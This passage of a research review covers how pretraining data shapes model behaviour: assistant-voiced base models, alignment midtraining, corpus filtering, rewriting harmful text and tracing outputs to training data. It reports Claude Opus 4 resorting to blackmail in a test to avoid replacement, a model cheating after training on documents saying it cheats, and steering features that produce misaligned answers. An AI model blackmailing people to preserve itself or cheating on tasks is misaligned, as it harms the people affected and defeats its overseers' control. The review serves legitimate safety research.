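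Phrases that report a chatbot's words, such as "the chatbot said", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. Šekrst concludes that pretraining data describes machines speaking, while post-training data consists of a machine's own speech. The counts support the claim about post-training data better than the one about pretraining data. Reported-speech phrases occur only once in the post-training data, but that collection is so small that it would contain about one even at Dolma's rate.

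Šekrst gave base models ten questions or statements about inner life in five settings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot and a request to say what had produced a sentence. Each checkpoint wrote 1,250 continuations. Pythia-410M, which was trained on the Pile, wrote as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The OLMo 2 base model, with about a billion parameters, wrote as an AI in 765 of roughly 40,000 continuations, and 74% of those came from the story about a chatbot. It did so in only 0.8% of its continuations of the plain question.

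Šekrst also divides the number of continuations in which the model speaks as an AI by the number that mention an AI in the third person:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{continuations with an AI as "I"}}{\text{continuations with an AI as "it"}}$$

The ratio was 0.008 for Pythia and 0.058 for the final OLMo 2 base model, but 1.95 for the finished assistant. The base model could write a talking machine as a character, but it seldom wrote as one. Some of the prompts mention chatbots, so the ratios apply only to these prompts and are not rates for unprompted text.

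The finished OLMo 2 assistant spoke as an AI in 33.8% of continuations when the text had the usual chat markers around it, but in only 5.2% without them. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and a jog through a park. This is probably because people write diaries, so the word "diary" suggested a human author more strongly than the chat markers suggested an AI.

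### Why a new base model may sound like an assistant

People who sample recent base models sometimes get text in an assistant's voice. Two obvious explanations are that the web now contains many chatbot transcripts, which filters may let through, and that developers now add instruction data (example requests with good answers) to pretraining. Qwen2's developers have said they did this. A model trained on such data in the last phase of pretraining is still a base model, but its corpus is no longer just a sample of the web.

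Šekrst expected the first explanation to hold. Dolma includes chatbot transcripts, so OLMo 2 should have picked up the assistant's stock phrases gradually during pretraining. To test this, Šekrst measured the probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have". It stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining and ended at 0.1%. "Access" had 96%, but that word could also follow "I don't have" in a sentence about a person. After training on about 0.65 billion tokens of the example conversations, the probability of "feelings" rose to 25%. During this training, the share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

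This favours instruction data as the main cause but doesn't rule out the web. OLMo 2 spoke as an AI about 13 times as often as Pythia even before post-training, and Dolma's chatbot text may be part of the reason, though the models also differ in size and design. Dolma's 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens is also a poor guide to crawls from 2025 or 2026, which could contain far more chatbot text. The conversations entered OLMo 2's training in a separate stage, with chat markers. If developers mix similar data into pretraining without the markers, models may learn to speak as an AI in ordinary text instead.

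A prompt can also make a base model write like an AI assistant when its training corpus contains hardly any chatbot text. In an informal test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". The labels had already assigned the role, and human assistants also refuse requests, so this isn't an example of a base model adopting the chatbot voice unprompted.

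No published experiment seems to separate the effects of web chatbot text and instruction data on how often base models write as an assistant. An experiment could do this by training four base models, with and without each kind of data, and counting how often each writes as an assistant when given only the start marker. Half of this comparison may already be possible with models from Tice and colleagues, who used a word list to remove pages with terms such as "large language model". Their filtered models were therefore trained on much less chatbot text than their unfiltered model. If the unfiltered model writes as an assistant more often, web text is at least partly responsible.

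### How far the effect reaches

The strongest reason to doubt Tice and colleagues' result is that the documents are so similar to the questions. The textbook questions only partly address this, since they involve the same sorts of dilemma. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of stories with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion. The stories reduced misalignment much less than the targeted documents did, even though midtraining included only 500 million tokens of those documents. They accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason the targeted documents worked. They also suggest that the stories had less effect because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery.

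In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported repeating the experiment with a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most of seven tests of chat behaviour, the first two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, there was no clear difference between the three copies' average scores.

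OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making the subject of misalignment more prominent to the model. If so, the model learns the documents' topic more than the side the AI takes in them. But these models were trained to reason and did so before answering, so the result doesn't show that the effect on base models is equally narrow.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* objects that post-training matters much more than the text a model is trained on beforehand. The group has a stake in the question, because its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AIs deceive their makers, is the kind of text at issue, and some of Tice and colleagues' questions came from it. The main evidence is an Anthropic experiment from 2025. Claude became more likely to cheat on a task after training on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats,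 but even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. The objection is a good one for assistants, but it doesn't apply to base models, which have had no post-training.

In a test with a fictional company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Showing this would require a model trained without such text. The closest is Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which still chose the misaligned option 31% of the time.

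Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training overrides the effect of documents a model was trained on earlier. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and wrote documents in which it either follows a charter of rules or seeks the highest profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of the charter documents, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

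They also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the later examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which the model followed these rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when they replaced every document that showed an AI applying the two rules with the same amount of text describing the rules. The model therefore learned less from descriptions than from demonstrations, which may be one reason OLMo 2 sounds so little like a chatbot after training on four trillion tokens that include many stories about chatbots.

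## Filtering the corpus before training

Longpre and colleagues made their models less toxic by removing toxic documents from C4, but the models also became worse at recognising toxicity. Developers have to find the documents to remove among billions of others, usually before training any model. Filters range from a list of web addresses to a classifier that scores every token, and the more precise ones generally take more compute.

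### Lists of addresses and words

The filter that needs the least compute is a blocklist of web addresses, like the one Olmo 3's developers used. It doesn't check the text of a page, so it misses every harmful page with an ordinary address. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) points out that profanity filters also miss subtler kinds of harm.

*Deep Ignorance* used a word list to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, dropped the terms that were also common in other biology papers, and kept 6,178. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. In a labelled test, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

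The list's precision on ordinary web text must be much lower than 44%, because over a third of the test documents were relevant and many of the others were hard cases. The list flagged 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. A classifier, run on the flagged documents at its ordinary threshold, confirmed only 0.9% of the corpus as relevant. If the classifier was right, filtering with the list alone would delete about eight harmless documents for each relevant one.

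A filter for abusive text probably wouldn't reach the same 98% recall, because an insult can consist entirely of everyday words, while the names of laboratory techniques rarely appear outside discussions of biology.

### Classifiers and language models

Running the list first reduced the computation needed, since the classifier had to process only the flagged documents. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers set the classifier's threshold at about 1%, so it removed even documents it rated only slightly likely to be harmful, but it still kept nearly half of the midtraining documents that the list had flagged. The pipeline misses harmful documents with fewer than two listed terms, because they never reach the classifier.

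A language model can score documents without a list. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each phrase *t* to the opening of each document *d* and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters calculate how probable the phrase was there:

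$$\text{score}(d) = \max_t \log p(t \mid d)$$

A racist slogan is more likely to follow a racist essay than a recipe, so a high score suggests a harmful document. Eleven people labelled a sample of documents. Of those the method proposed to remove, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or rebutted harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Of those it proposed to keep, 0.7% were harmful. If the proposed removals were the top tenth by score, as the paper's description suggests, deleting them would remove about 61% of the harmful documents. Ngo and colleagues chose a higher threshold, which deleted 3.7% of the corpus.

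Models with 355 million parameters trained on the filtered text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with a word list. The method checks only the opening of a page, so it can't detect abuse that starts later. It also needs a fairly large model to do the filtering, since models with 128 and 355 million parameters didn't reliably find the text to remove.

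In a newer version of the idea, Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rate each document's safety from 0 to 5 according to written instructions. They then kept the worse of its rating and a small classifier's. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. Reading a token with the 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 14 billion operations, more than the roughly 10 billion needed to train their 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. For a model a hundred times larger, the same scoring would add only about 1.4% to the compute used for training.

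### Cutting tokens instead of documents

All these filters keep or remove whole documents, so a good page with one bad paragraph is either kept or lost in full. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to learn much that was dangerous, so they tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

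The researchers labelled tokens using a tool that breaks down a Gemma model's internal activity into interpretable features. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This marks whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the word "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

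One version of the filter leaves the marked tokens visible but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The other also replaces them with a "hidden" marker. With replacement, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

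After further training to answer questions, the models trained on data filtered by token or by document did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. In free text, the token-filtered models answered health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some answers were confident nonsense, and others fell into loops, such as one about bone cysts that kept repeating "bacteria". The loops fit Pipis and colleagues' explanation that a model repeats itself when it can't predict what should come next, so filtering can cause repetition even as it prevents another unwanted behaviour.

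Token filtering looks well suited to removing abuse from comment threads, because it could cut an insult and keep the article above it. But Rathi and Radford tested it only on medical content.

### Ignorance that lasts

The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion in midtraining. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives results for base models. The biology questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

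| Filter in main training, then in midtraining | Biology, options shown together | Biology, each answer scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list, word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, word list plus classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately. They did better when shown all the options together, perhaps because the options give clues to the right answer. On the full version of this test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

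The filtered models also resisted learning the missing information later, even when the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much of this training. But the filtered models could still understand and use the information when a passage in the prompt supplied it.

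### Why a tendency is harder to remove

Filtering for toxicity hasn't given comparable protection. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify, and Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe documents could make a model easier to attack. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

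The paper's proposed explanation distinguishes knowledge from propensity. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model trained without them can't work it out from the rest. For example, reading novels won't teach someone the dose of a particular drug. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. Insults use ordinary words and grammar, and a model can learn what contempt sounds like from fiction, court reports or film dialogue. A few examples in a prompt may then be enough for the model to combine these into insults.

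In the mixture account, filtering out rare knowledge removes a whole distribution over texts, *p<sub>k</sub>*, so even a strong prompt cannot elicit those texts. Filtering out abuse lowers its share, *w<sub>k</sub>*, but the model can still approximate *p<sub>k</sub>* from other text. Abuse should then become rarer in unprompted samples, as Welbl and colleagues found. A suitable prompt could still elicit it, so filtering for toxicity can fail as a defence against attack.

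Rathi and Radford similarly trained their models to refuse health questions. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests no more often. They suggest that the filtered model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text.

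A simpler possible explanation is that toxicity filters miss more of their target text, and nobody has yet removed enough of it. Even a filter with the 79% recall of Mendu and colleagues' labelling prompt would leave about 1.6 million toxic documents in C4. The knowledge explanation seems likely to be at least partly right, but no experiment has yet removed both kinds of text equally thoroughly and compared how easily models recover them.

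### Rewriting and tagging harmful documents

Maini and colleagues changed what their models learned from harmful documents by rewriting them instead of deleting them. They had a language model rewrite documents with safety scores of 1 to 3 so that the text explained the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst documents, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

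The researchers also kept some harmful text and inserted a special tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The tag never appears in safe text, so a high probability of the tag suggests that the output is becoming harmful. While the model writes, the software compares several continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. CTRL's source codes worked similarly.

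Base models were tested on harmful requests rewritten as passages to complete. The ordinary model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained with the full set of changes. Because the prompts were made from harmful requests, the test is closer to measuring whether a model can write harmful text than how often it does so unprompted.

After safety training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences between them returned when the researchers trained them further on school mathematics. The table shows how often each model complied after that further training. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above.

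| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled after post-training and mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with the tag-avoiding search | about 8% |

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the main evidence that deletion can backfire, but it comes from models that had been through two later rounds of training, so it doesn't show whether a base model trained only on safe documents writes more abuse unprompted. The further gains are also less surprising than they look, since the refusal dialogues demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures. Rewriting probably affects ordinary output too. The rewritten collection has about 100 billion tokens, and if the mixture account is right, a model trained on it will sometimes write earnest conversations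 between parents and children without being asked.

### Reflections added throughout training

Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents in the training data and had a language model add short first-person reflections to them, based on a "constitution" of values the researchers had written. They annotated every document whose safety score was 3 or worse (5.5% of the tokens), along with an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections follow a special "assistant" marker and average 53 tokens, so they make up only about 0.5% of the training data.

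The experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion. At each size, one model trained on the unfiltered corpus and another on a filtered version. The harmful documents stayed in the filtered model's training batches but were excluded from the loss, so both models received the other documents in the same order.

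All the published results were measured after post-training. On moral dilemmas for AI systems, the larger model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the plain model. At the smaller size, the difference was about 2 points. The larger model with reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values. The plain and filtered models both favoured learning and creativity, so filtering harmful text did little to change the model's priorities.

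In one test at the smaller model size, the researchers kept the reflections but excluded the harmful documents from the loss, and the model followed the constitution hardly better than the plain model. This suggests that deleting harmful documents might lose something useful, because the model seems to have needed to learn the harmful text as well as the comment on it. The benefit in the moral dilemmas was also small unless post-training used answers in the same style as the reflections.

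### When to intervene

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the *Safety Pretraining* data to test timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, switching from safe documents only to the rewritten, refusal and tagged data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

Among the base models, those that switched after 20% or 60% of training completed the fewest harmful requests under ordinary sampling, and the one that never switched completed the most. The added data therefore worked better than deletion alone, but none of the four models trained on the raw corpus, so we can't tell whether deletion alone was worse than not filtering. With the tag-avoiding search, the model that trained on the added data from the start did best, presumably because it had longer to learn what the tag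 meant.

The pattern was similar after instruction training. After further training on mathematics, switching at 20% gave the safest results under ordinary sampling. Models that switched earlier were also trained on more of the new data, so timing isn't the only difference between them. But if quantity alone mattered, switching at the beginning should always have given the safest results.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* controls better for the amount of safety text. The researchers trained two models on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of web text, in opposite orders, and then gave both the same post-training. The last stage of post-training reduced refusal of harmful requests by an average of 21 percentage points over three tests when the safety text came last, and by 36 when it came first. Putting the safety text last also made models refuse more harmless requests.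 The benefit of putting it last nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion others instead of 49 billion.

Minder and colleagues also found that adding reflections in midtraining alone improved resistance to attacks, but choices in moral dilemmas improved only when reflections were included from the start of training. Refusal may therefore depend more on text seen late in training, while a model's values may depend more on long exposure.

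None of these timing studies measured what models write without a prompt. The closest evidence is DFM Decoder's rapid switch to Danish, which suggests that a developer worried about unprompted output should clean the midtraining data especially carefully. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't test this, because all of its fully trained filtered models had a filter in both phases.

### Who loses by filtering

Researchers have been concerned since at least 2021 about what filters remove by mistake. That year, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list deleted text in African American English about seven times as often as text in White-aligned English. Other early research found that hate speech classifiers reproduced their labellers' stereotypes, and that filtering out identity terms could make models work worse for the people those terms describe. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier,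 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check the text going into and out of a deployed model. They tested them on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. C4's list of sexual words flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, as well as 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern. A list of racial and misogynist slurs, however, flagged cisgender mentions more often than transgender ones (5.7% versus 3.5%).

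These percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not of all sentences about each group, so they can distort differences between groups. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and the word list accounts for 8 of them, while they flag 100 of 1,000 about another group and the list accounts for 50. The list's rate is then 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it deletes about six times as many sentences about the second. The audit shows that the filters treat groups differently, but measuring how much more text each group loses would require a comparison over all sentences.

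Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence described how to examine a wart, and a student objected that removing the sentence would deprive people with warts of health information. The 88.5% probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

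Such errors can affect how a model writes about a group as well as how often. Suppose 10 of 100 documents about a group are hostile, and a filter deletes 40 of the harmless ones because of their vocabulary but only 2 of the hostile ones. The hostile share rises from 10% to 14%. A model trained on the remaining text would mention the group less often, and a larger share of those mentions would be hostile.

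### What a fair test of a filter needs

A fair test of filtering has to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same amount of training. *Deep Ignorance* does this by replacing the deleted documents, which works if the replacements are similar in quality and subject. Minder and colleagues instead excluded harmful documents from the loss, which keeps the data in the same order but leaves the model with 5.5% fewer tokens to learn from. A control that excludes the same number of harmless tokens, like the one Trhlik and colleagues used, would show whether that reduction affects the results.

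The test also needs a scoring method that doesn't miss the same things as the filter. Ngo and colleagues came close to this by filtering with trigger phrases and scoring the models' output with Perspective. Perspective gave low toxicity scores to most of the text their method had removed, so the improvement did not come simply from using the same criteria to filter the data and score the output.

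Finally, researchers should sample the base model both with and without prompts, before any post-training. Without prompts, Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model wrote toxic passages about 0.7% of the time. If a filter halved that rate, researchers would need nearly 7,000 passages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs with and without the filter.

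## Searching the corpus for the source of an output

In data attribution, researchers start from one output and look for the training documents it came from. Filtering experiments work in the other direction, from the data to the model's behaviour. A search of Ministral's training data might show whether the homework page it wrote when asked about the First World War was a copy, but Mistral hasn't published that data. The developers of OLMo and Comma have published theirs.

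### Indexing trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, which works much like the alphabetical order of a dictionary. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
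|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| aabaca | 1 |
| abaca | 2 |
| aca | 4 |
| baca | 3 |
| ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column. Each occurrence of a search term is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts all those suffixes next to each other. The first four suffixes begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Only one of them begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once.

To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the sorted list, works out which half the phrase must be in, then repeats the check on that half. Searching six trillion entries takes about 43 steps. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the list. An index of 1.4 trillion tokens took up 10 terabytes and took two days to build on a machine with 128 processor cores. It counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

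Dolma 3, the corpus used to train OLMo 3, is larger. Barmina and colleagues indexed about 6 trillion tokens of it, which took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and produced a 52-terabyte index. A machine with 128 processors would need roughly three weeks to build the index, but would only have to build it once.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a method from genetics research to compress the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Compression slows searches because the software has to rebuild parts of the text as it goes. Counting how often a 1,000-character string appears can take 25 seconds.

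### OLMoTrace, step by step

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on the uncompressed index that links a model's output to matching training documents. Suppose a model writes these 25 words, and each word is one token:

> The keeper of the lighthouse counted the gulls at dawn. Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person who feeds them in winter.

The tool first finds the longest matching spans. These are stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus and aren't part of a longer match. A span can't continue past a full stop or a line break. Suppose the tool finds six:

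- "The keeper of the lighthouse"
- "counted the gulls"
- "gulls at dawn"
- "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person"
- "to any person who feeds them"
- "feeds them in winter"

The tool needs only one main lookup for each starting word, using all the text from that word to the end of the output. The corpus probably doesn't contain the whole stretch, but the lookup still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that position must share the longest opening with it of any text in the corpus, just as a misspelled word would fall beside dictionary words that start the same way.

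Next, the tool keeps the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of output, rounded up. Here it keeps two. It measures rarity by multiplying together the frequencies of the words in the span:

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(\text{word}_i)$$

"The keeper of the lighthouse" has three very common words, so its product might be about 10<sup>−15</sup>. The product for "To any person who feeds them" might be about 10<sup>−19</sup>, and the one for the line from the software licence would be far lower still, so the last two are kept. In the developers' tests, choosing the rarest spans led to more relevant documents than choosing the longest.

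The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If a span occurs more than ten times, as the licence line would, the tool picks ten occurrences at random. The phrase about feeding might occur only once, in a park notice.

The tool now merges overlapping spans for display, so it highlights "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person who feeds them" as one passage, even though no document contains the whole passage. SimpleTrace, a version by Barmina and colleagues, merges two spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus. Without this check, some of the long copies they counted could have been two short ones joined together. SimpleTrace also lets spans cross sentence boundaries, which keeps code and licences in one piece.

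Finally, the tool ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score that is higher when a document shares more words with the prompt and the output, especially uncommon ones. The ranking measures topic similarity. In a test on 98 conversations, a language model judged the top document relevant 63% of the time. Tracing an average-length answer (458 tokens) through 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about 4.5 seconds.

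### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the retrieved document caused the output, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users against inferring that it did. In the lighthouse example, the tool shows ten random files containing the licence. Deleting those ten from the corpus would almost certainly not change the output, because so many other copies would remain.

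Short matches also happen by chance. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus from which they had removed overlapping documents. At a typical point in a document, the previous six tokens had still appeared together somewhere in the corpus.

A model can also reproduce a training passage because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued with its most likely next tokens. It got the next ten tokens exactly right for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying didn't require memory of the passage. It got the next 50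 tokens exactly right for 0.74% of the training passages and only one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

This supports the common threshold of 50 tokens, which began as a convention in research on extracting training data. Fifty tokens is about 150 to 200 characters. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used 50 characters instead, because chat assistants answering ordinary requests copy less than models under attack. Matches of that length included both rare memorised strings and stock phrases. To estimate how much of the overlap came from memory, the researchers asked assistants for news articles about events before and after the end of their training data. The overlap with the web was almost twice as high for the earlier events. If the two sets of events were otherwise alike,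 perhaps half of the overlap for the earlier events would have occurred without any memory of the coverage.

No single match length rules out chance for every kind of text. A model is unlikely to reproduce fifty tokens of an encyclopedia article by chance, but it could easily match fifty tokens of an empty table or a numbered list. Cooper and colleagues' test used Wikipedia, while most of the long copies that Barmina and colleagues found in unprompted text were code, licences and templates, and they didn't calibrate the threshold on comparable text from outside the training data. Chance seems unlikely to explain a full licence, but it could explain some of the code. Testing OLMo 3 on code written after its training data was collected would show how much.

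### Outputs without a match

An output can have a source in the corpus even if an exact search finds nothing. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by retraining models. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word when given the first half, about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

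The new models could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers picked a few of these at random, searched for near-duplicates, and found some for each. When they instead deleted any stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could finish only about 1% of the passages, and a larger share of those were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

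The same experiment is also some of the best evidence that exact matches matter. When only the exact copies were removed from the training data, the model failed to reproduce at least 60% of the passages, although chance differences between training runs probably explain some of these failures. But the experiment removed all the copies at once, so it doesn't show what any single document contributed.

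Searches that tolerate small differences in wording can find some of the near-duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. A search for "olympics gold medalist" therefore also finds "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist". Trying every combination of similar words would take far too long, so the software builds the phrase one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. It also allows for added or missing words. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, with an index of 21.6 terabytes, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

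Yoneda and colleagues used flexible search to look for test questions that had leaked into a training corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and flexible search flagged 36 more. They read those 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. One was a puzzle about two numbers with a sum of 25, which appeared in the corpus with a sum of 139. The other seven were false matches, which are more common with looser matching. A phrase long enough to avoid false matches in exact search may therefore be too short for flexible search. Flexible search also compares words one at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

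Code has a similar problem, because a programmer or a model can rename every variable without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on renamed code with windows of seven tokens but poorly with windows longer than 15. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated files.

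None of these searches would help much with a newly worded insult or threat. Models also rarely copy long passages when given everyday sentences, so most of their output in ordinary use has no long match in the corpus. To trace newly worded abuse, researchers need a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on wording.

### Tracing by internal features

One such measure comes from the model's internal activity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

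At each token, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B holds a list of 4,096 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few items from a large catalogue:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction called a feature, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how active that feature is. The catalogue for Llama has about 131,000 features, but the method is called sparse because only 64 are active at any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that make it most active. One feature might be most active on sarcasm and another on polite refusals.

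Vetter and colleagues studied four assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared which features were active in the two copies. They chose 126 of the features that differed most, all with descriptions that seemed relevant, such as manipulation or mockery.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered a well-behaved copy by adding a multiple of one feature's direction:

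$$h' = h + \alpha d_f$$

A language model then judged 240 answers to eight open-ended questions. About 20% of the chosen features produced misaligned answers that still made sense. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates when users try to talk an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

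The 62% is the best result from 29 features at several strengths, so it may be slightly inflated. The best features in the other three models reached between 16% and 35%. But luck can't explain the general result. In the three models where the researchers also tried random features from the same pool, the average best rate for random features was at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. Turning features down also reduced misaligned answers in some misaligned models, to about 1% in the best cases.

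### Villains, domination and sarcasm

To look for the source of these features, Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents from a Dolma 3 mix, split equally among 24 topics. They ran the documents through the models and, for each feature, ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

Stories and character descriptions about villains, manipulation and domination ranked highest for several features, including the strongest one. Other features responded to accounts of coercive control, some by victims of abuse, and to reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Many of the top documents were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. The features for sarcasm responded to a tone that appears across many subjects, so an audit that sorted pages by topic would miss this material. The ranking can't replace an audit, because it gives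 every topic an equal share and so doesn't show how common each kind of page is.

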